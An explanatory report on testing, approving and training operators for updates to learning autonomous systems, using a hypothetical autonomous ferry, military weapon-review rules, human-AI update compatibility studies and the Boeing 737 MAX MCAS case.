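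**Silent trial.** For the next few weeks, the new version runs on the ferries alongside the old one. It receives the same live images and makes its own decisions, but does not control the thrusters. Engineers examine cases where the two versions disagree. The trial can reveal problems in situations that nobody had thought to record, without putting passengers at risk.

Like a replay, though, a silent trial becomes less informative after the first decision on which the two versions differ. It can also be hard to tell which version was right. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Somebody has to simulate what would have happened if the car hadn't braked.

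**Staged release.** The company then lets the new version control one ferry for two weeks, or 560 crossings. If no dangerous failures occur, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 190 crossings. Installing the update on all ten ferries at once would produce ten times as much evidence in the same time, but would also expose ten times as many crossings to any fault. If the new version fails dangerously once in 200 crossings, the company can expect about three failures with one ferry and 28 with ten. Salako and Muhammad cite "confidence bootstrapping", a formal method for such decisions by Bishop and colleagues. It limits early use to keep the risk small, and safe operation then supports stronger predictions for the next stage. The first ferry should not be the one in the quietest harbour, because its record would show little about the others.

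**Monitoring.** Collisions are too rare to provide an early warning, so the company counts more frequent events, such as sudden stops, close passes and supervisor takeovers. It should decide before the release how many of these would make it halt the release. Otherwise, people who want the release to succeed may find an innocent explanation for each one. The season or the traffic can also change these counts, which is another reason to keep some ferries on the old version for comparison.

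If the new version performs badly, the company can reinstall the old one. This is often the fastest remedy, as it was for Tesla and OpenAI, but it works only if the company has kept the old version compatible with the current maps, hardware and data formats. If a ferry learns in use, the company also needs a saved copy of what the ferry had learned before the update. Reinstalling the old version also brings back any faults that the update had fixed.

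These steps find the more frequent faults early and limit how many people are exposed to the rest, but none of them can prove that the new version causes fewer deaths than a human crew would.

### Freezing a model or approving its changes in advance

The simplest rule for a system that learns is to freeze it before use. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) notes that freezing simplifies testing and makes a system more predictable, but leaves it less able to adapt to new circumstances and to opponents who change their methods. Freezing also doesn't cover the next update, so regulators need a further rule for updates.

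Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers of medical devices to get changes approved in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

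Article 43 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

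Both rules work best for changes that people can describe beforehand, such as those in the ferry that can learn only passing distances between 80 m and 150 m. Nobody can describe in advance how a retrained detector will differ from the old one, but a plan can still specify the test that the detector has to pass. For example, it may have to miss no more kayaks than before in rain, fog or darkness. The authority then approves the test rather than the change itself, so failures that the test doesn't cover can get through.

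### How the US military retests its weapons

Directive 3000.09 of the U.S. Department of Defense requires checks after any change to an autonomous weapon that has passed its initial operational tests. The checks must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states", which are variables or sets of variables that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state requires its own tests. If an update changes how the weapon can move from one state to another, the Pentagon's testing office may require new tests of the whole system.

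Suppose a weapon can be searching, tracking or engaging. An update that adds a fourth state, such as waiting for an operator's confirmation, clearly needs new tests under this rule. A retrained detector is a harder case because it may leave the states and the permitted moves between them unchanged, yet cause the weapon to go from tracking to engaging in response to different objects. The general duty to check safety features would still apply, but whether the more specific duties did would depend on how finely the testers had defined the states.

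Larger changes need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. A change requires this approval if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become so substantially different that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. The directive doesn't specify how much an algorithm must change to be substantially different. It exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent need. The rules apply only to weapons that meet the directive's definitions, which are disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them.

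The directive also requires that the military be able to change these weapons quickly. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data, and officials must verify before fielding that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a repair is also an update that may cause new faults, and making it quickly leaves less time to look for them. The directive requires both speed and testing but doesn't set out how to choose between them when there isn't time for both.

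### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. Many states review a weapon only once, before adopting it. Kwik quotes a warning by Boulanin and colleagues that learning after deployment could make such a review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". He accepts that the concern has some basis but considers it overstated, because changing individual parameters doesn't fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves.

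Several states require a new review after a modification, but if a system learns gradually, it is difficult to say when that duty begins. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, the ferry's passing distance fell by one metre at each encounter, from 100 m to 40 m. No single step would have seemed important enough for a new review, although the total change was clearly dangerous. A limit on the total change since the last review would solve this for a passing distance, but for a neural network the limit would have to apply to test results instead of parameters.

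The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. As with Schuller's test, a weapon that does not change between tested updates is more likely to meet that standard than one that learns freely in combat, provided its users know which version they have.

### Failures that appear without any change

Most rules on new approval apply when the system or its surroundings change. Kwik argues that they miss an important kind of case. He imagines drones that have passed extensive tests, including tests with the region's usual clothing. In use, the drones mistake civilians for targets when they see a traditional pattern from one particular angle. Several platoons have similar incidents over a month, but each commander knows of only one and treats it as an accident. Because the fault was there from the beginning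 and only people's knowledge of the drones has changed, a rule about modifications would not require a new review.

Kwik therefore proposes that military lawyers treat every approval as provisional. They would keep collecting data after deployment, without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learned something new. They might, for example, prohibit using the drones in regions where many people wear such patterns. Kwik expects a formal review to take longer than the month in which the incidents occurred. Commanders would therefore also need to share reports with each other and their superiors, so that somebody could notice the pattern of incidents and intervene sooner.

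This is a recommendation, not an existing legal duty, and it would be expensive for states with few resources. Even if states followed it, the first civilians might die before anyone discovered the fault. The strongest argument for it is that without it, those deaths could still happen and more could follow. Engineers would also have to turn each incident into a regression test, or an update could bring back a fault that people believed they had fixed.

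Experience with driverless cars suggests that surprises of this kind are common. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, sorted the causes of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023:

| Cause | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, often with sudden braking | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
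| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

In the first row, Cummings counts crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind after the car braked for an obstacle that apparently wasn't there. The word "possible" matters because some of those drivers may have been following too closely, since about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions. Even so, the two kinds of crash that caused most of the trouble became apparent only after the cars were on real roads.

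Cummings concludes that armed forces should not rely on simulation alone to test AI in weapons, because they might never discover such faults. She wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges and agree on detailed test procedures. Her argument is convincing for new weapons and major changes, but it is harder to apply to frequent updates because nobody can repeat months of physical testing every few weeks. Silent trials can partly make up for this, but the most important test conditions occur only in combat, where an opponent is trying to deceive the weapon.

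### Whether proven reliability makes explanation unnecessary

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that armed forces expect too much from explainable AI. He says a soldier needs to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and can know this without being able to explain its decisions. Many autonomous weapons already in service support his point. For example, a close-in weapon system, which defends a ship against missiles, identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading, and its operators learn from training and experience when to rely on it. Wood compares more complex systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can predict their behaviour without a full explanation.

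He accepts that explanations are valuable to engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a fault. For users, he thinks close, well-practised cooperation with the machine matters far more. Explanations could even do harm by making users feel that mistakes are less likely. The heatmap experiment by Schuff and colleagues gives this worry some support.

Wood's argument works well for a weapon that stays the same. A handler who has worked with a dog for three years can rely on that experience because it is still the same dog. But an update can give every drone in a unit a new detector overnight, and the operators' experience is then with a machine they no longer have. The update also makes the statistical evidence out of date. By the $3/p$ rule, a drone that has flown 3,000 missions without a serious error probably makes fewer than one per 1,000 missions. If the new detector has flown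 only 30 missions, even a perfect record can't rule out an error rate of one in 15.

Explanations can help engineers judge how confident to be that the new detector is no worse than the old one, which determines how many of the 3,000 old missions still count. If they know that the old detector recognised vehicles by their shape, and can show that the new one does too, they have a reason to carry over more of the old record. If they find that the new detector relies on the colour of the ground, they know which tests to repeat. Engineers do this work, so Wood may be right that the soldier doesn't need the explanation. But the soldier's ability to predict the weapon then depends on the engineers having one, and this dependence grows as the software changes more often.

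## Training operators after an update

Engineers may know how a new detector differs from the old one, but the ferry's supervisor has to use that knowledge within seconds. Supervisors learn from experience when the ferry makes mistakes. One might find that it detects sailing boats well but often misses kayaks at dusk, and so watch the screen more closely then. Psychologists call this understanding of a machine a mental model. An update can change when the ferry makes mistakes without changing the supervisor's mental model.

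### How experience becomes misleading

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that a more accurate AI can make the people who use it perform worse. The group's shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, also describes the experiment. Online workers judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, which might be on every blue square. Accepting Marvin's advice earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers who didn't trust the advice could have the answer computed instead, which earned nothing.

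Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and after 75 objects the researchers raised this to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin still made mistakes on the same kinds of objects, or on only some of them, such as small blue squares. For others, it made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. These workers did worse than they would have done with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

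The payments show how this can happen. Suppose the mistakes are perfectly regular, and that after an incompatible update none of them falls where the old ones did. The average earnings per object, in cents, would be:

| What the worker does | Before the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the old pattern | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows the current pattern | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
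| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After the incompatible update, a worker who follows the old pattern still accepts Marvin's advice on 80 of every 100 objects, but that advice is now wrong for 15 of the 80. The worker would earn more by dropping the pattern and accepting all the advice. After a compatible update, following the old pattern does no harm, even if nobody tells the worker about the update.

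Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

For the ferry's two detectors in the earlier example, this is 9,120 out of 9,500, or 0.96. The other 4% are the negative flips. The researchers also trained simple models on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The later models were better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76, probably in part because the first training set was so small.

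Bansal and colleagues found that penalizing new errors during training could often improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the idea by tailoring the penalty to each user. That would be difficult on a ferry, where several supervisors take turns using the same detector.

Marvin's users had an easier job than a ferry supervisor. They saw a mistake about once in every five objects and learned the result immediately. Suppose the ferry's detector misses one kayak in 50, and a supervisor sees 60 kayaks a month. If the developer updates the detector monthly, the supervisor will see about one miss per version, far too few to reveal a pattern.

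### Whether people notice a change

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to look for other photographs of the person in an American Civil War portrait. Each person did eight searches using facial recognition software, which suggested possible matches and switched at random, without notice, between an old model and a new one. The new model returned far fewer suggestions than the old one (20 on average, compared with 378) but found more of the correct matches (76%, compared with 54%).

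Participants could see the number of suggestions, yet they were right only 49% of the time about whether the model had changed since their previous search. They noticed 57% of the real changes, but also reported a change in 62% of cases where there was none. With the better model, they identified 63% of the correct matches among its suggestions, compared with 56% for the old model, but they were no better at rejecting false ones. Eight searches are too few to form strong habits, so an experienced supervisor might notice more.

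Announcing a new version is not enough either. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification website that a new model was available, but not how it differed. After two weeks, the users had formed conflicting theories. One speculated the new model could read writing on the photographs. Another thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

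Some drivers test updates themselves. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta). One driver tried each release on the same stretches of road. If the car repeatedly did something very bad on one stretch, the driver stopped using the system there until the next release. This is a form of regression testing and a sensible reaction to frequent updates, but it takes place in public traffic and can't reveal a new fault on a road the driver didn't try.

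### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious known case of operators not being told about a change involved conventional software that followed written rules, so it provides a good deal of evidence about undisclosed changes but none about machine learning.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) listed several contributing factors, including the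 design of MCAS and maintenance problems. They also found that the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond.

US regulators grade the training that pilots need when they move between versions of an aircraft. Level A can consist of reading, Level B adds aids such as computer lessons, and Level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose Level B for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the 737 MAX. According to an investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing had a strong commercial interest in this outcome because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

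During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at much lower speeds. An FAA group was responsible for setting the training level. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the change. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The group's 2017 report on training did not mention MCAS, and neither did the training material that airlines based on the report.

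Operators who know about a fault may still be unable to overcome it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand.

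The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found a related weakness in Boeing's tests, which reproduced the movement that MCAS could cause but not the faulty sensor reading behind it. Without the several other warnings that reading would have set off, the test pilots had a simpler problem to solve than the crews in the accidents.

Before allowing the MAX to fly passengers again in the United States, the FAA required changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the sensors show too steep an angle, and can't push harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column. Pilots also had to study MCAS and practise in a full flight simulator, including moving the stabiliser by hand.

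### What the training should contain

For the ferry, post-update training could start with what the supervisor will see. The new detector gives some kayaks higher scores, so the ferry will turn for kayaks that it used to ignore. The briefing should then cover any changed limits, such as a lower maximum wind speed, and the kinds of cases the new version handles worse. These weaker cases are the easiest to leave out. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) reports one expert's view that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

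Engineers can start from the list of negative flips, but telling a supervisor that there were 380 of them doesn't help. They have to look for a pattern that a person can recognise on a screen, such as kayaks against low sun. If they can't find one, they should say that the new errors appear scattered, so that the supervisor knows not to rely on old impressions of where the ferry is safe.

Supervisors also need practice, because they tend to carry old habits over to a new system. The developer can replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and show the results side by side. An experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) suggests how to choose the recordings. In it, 280 people corrected the moves of a simple program that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the program switched to a new version,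 which could be better or worse. Some people saw both versions on the grid they had just corrected, and others saw them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

When the new version was worse overall, 73% of the people shown the greatest difference judged it correctly, compared with 42% of those shown the familiar grid. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and people found the familiar grid more helpful for seeing what their corrections had changed. A ferry company should therefore not choose practice cases by asking supervisors which ones they liked. The task was much simpler than running a ferry, and the participants were not professional operators, so the size of the effect may differ for ferry supervisors.

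Practice on the cases where the two versions differ most could also mislead supervisors. A supervisor who sees 20 missed kayaks in an hour may start taking over far too often. The briefing should cover how common such cases are, and the recordings should include ordinary encounters that both versions handle the same way.

Before the release, the company should check that supervisors understand the change. It could show them ten recordings they haven't seen, pause each one just before the ferry acts, and ask whether the new version will turn. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. The experiment by Schuff and colleagues suggests that asking supervisors whether they feel ready would be a poor substitute.

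*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a harder test. In the planned experiment, people would work with an AI in the video game Minecraft. The experimenters would introduce random errors into the AI's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could work out why it was behaving oddly. A ferry supervisor could do a similar exercise in a simulator. The exercise should include the alarms and confusion that would accompany the real fault, as the 737 MAX tests showed.

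If many supervisors fail, the briefing may be inadequate, or the new version may be too hard to predict. Either is a reason to delay the release or restrict its use. The company should also record which version each supervisor has trained on. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on cars that adapt to their drivers, similarly argues for traceable software versions, so that researchers can link a decline in drivers' readiness to the change that caused it. It also calls for long-term studies of whether drivers recognise a car's changed limits.

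### Training duties in existing rules

Aviation has the most developed duty to train people after a change, because regulators set the level of training according to the differences between two versions. Rules for other autonomous systems are looser:

| Rule | When the duty applies | What people should receive |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | When pilots move to a version that differs significantly | Differences training, in a simulator if necessary |
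| UN Regulation No. 156, for road vehicles | When a manufacturer updates a vehicle wirelessly | Information about the update and changed functions |
| Directive 3000.09, for US weapons | Before use, with periodic reviews of the training | Training in the system's capabilities and proper use |
| IMO code, for autonomous cargo ships | When an operator is assigned to a ship | Familiarisation with the ship and its systems |

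Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to inform drivers at the right moment, but a message on a screen can be enough. Manufacturers don't have to check that the driver has read or understood the message.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires it to certify that operators have been trained, and to review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. An annual review could meet this requirement even if the weapon had been updated several times since the last one. The directive's testing rules are stricter because they apply to each change.

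Paragraph 8.2.5 of the code that IMO adopted recommends re-evaluating a ship's concept of operations (the document that describes how the ship will work) after any change to the ship's software. But section 14.4 ties familiarisation to an operator's assignment to a ship. An operator who has supervised the same ship for two years could therefore receive a new detector without any new familiarisation under that section.

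Other parts of the code support a broader reading. Remote operators should be "fully familiar" with a ship before they take responsibility for a watch, and should always be prepared to take over from its autonomous functions. An operator probably could not meet either standard without knowing about a major update. An explicit link between paragraph 8.2.5 and section 14.4 would remove the doubt.

### What frequent training costs

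Suppose a company has 120 operators, releases an update every week and gives each operator a 20-minute briefing. The briefings take

$$120 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\ \text{hour} \times 52 = 2{,}080\ \text{hours a year}$$

This is roughly one full-time job, not counting time spent preparing the material or practising in a simulator. The company may be able to spare the hours, but each operator would also have to learn 52 sets of changes and remember which ones still apply.

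If the changes were grouped into monthly releases and each briefing took 45 minutes, the total would fall to 1,080 hours, and operators would have longer to get used to each version. But safety fixes would wait longer. A fix that is ready on a random day waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release, and three or four days for a weekly one. If the fault causes one dangerous event every ten days across the fleet, about 1.5 such events would occur before the fix arrives on a monthly schedule, and about 0.35 on a weekly one.

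It makes more sense to separate urgent fixes from other changes. The company can release a fix for a dangerous fault immediately, with a short message to operators and temporary restrictions if the fix changes the ferry's behaviour in other ways. Returning to the previous version has the advantage that operators already know it. Improvements that can wait would go into the next monthly release.

The company could also match the training to the change, as aviation does. Suppose 40 of the 52 weekly releases change nothing operators need to know about, ten need a 20-minute briefing and two need a two-hour simulator session. The total is then 880 hours, and operators practise for the changes that matter most. But somebody has to decide how to classify each release, and the 737 MAX shows why the developer shouldn't do this alone. An independent assessor should base the decision on replays and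 tests, not on how much code has changed.

If the company releases an update in stages, one supervisor may also spend a few weeks watching two ferries that respond differently to the same kayak. The company can avoid this by training a few supervisors first and assigning them only to the updated ferry.

### Why training can't keep up with continuous learning

This training depends on the new version staying the same long enough for operators to learn it. If a ferry keeps learning how much distance to leave when passing other vessels, a briefing on its behaviour could be wrong within days, and operators of its sister ship in another harbour would need a different briefing.

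Puscas also notes that trainers can't easily show operators how a learning system will behave, because it will learn different things in use than it did during training. The surroundings and the operator's mental model are changing as well. Marvin's users could recover from an incompatible update because the new pattern stayed fixed. If it had kept changing, their experience would have kept going out of date.

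Operators can still learn the limits on what a system can learn. If the ferry can learn only distances between 80 m and 150 m, a supervisor can train once for that range and take over whenever the ferry goes outside it. With a neural network, the company could store what the network learns and install it on set dates, after testing it and training the supervisors. The ferry would then adapt more slowly, and its learning would in effect become a series of updates.

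### What displays can and cannot add

A display can help with changes that are too recent for training. It can show the learning ferry's current passing distance or the software version in use. After an update, the ferry could run the old detector in the background and alert the supervisor when the old version would have acted differently. These alerts would draw attention to a change when it mattered, but frequent alerts would soon distract the supervisor.

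*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous ships. It found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in emergencies and handovers of control. It recommends simple displays that show the collision risk and which navigation rule the ship is applying, and realistic simulators for training. For the ferry, such a display might show that the planned route passes behind a kayak, and how close the ferry is expected to come.

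A display based on the detector's output can't show a kayak that the detector has missed. The supervisor also needs the original camera image and enough time to look at it. An update can also change what the detector's scores mean. Suppose nine out of ten objects that the old detector scored at 0.60 were real, but only seven out of ten that the new detector scores at 0.60 are. The display looks the same, so a supervisor who relies on the score will now be wrong more often.

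Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI's reasoning make the operator's task more complex, which can weaken human control. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts what it explains and when. This could prevent overload, but the operator would also have to learn how the display behaves, and updates could change that too.

In 2003, a US Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to Puscas, the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and they had too little training for such a complex system. She concludes that good interface design can't make up for poor training. But even well-trained people make more mistakes the longer they watch a machine they rarely have to correct.

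In one proposal she describes, the system asks for help when it is unsure, so the operator doesn't have to notice every problem. The ferry could ask the operator about a kayak that scores just below the threshold, but it would not ask about one that the new detector confidently mistakes for a wave.
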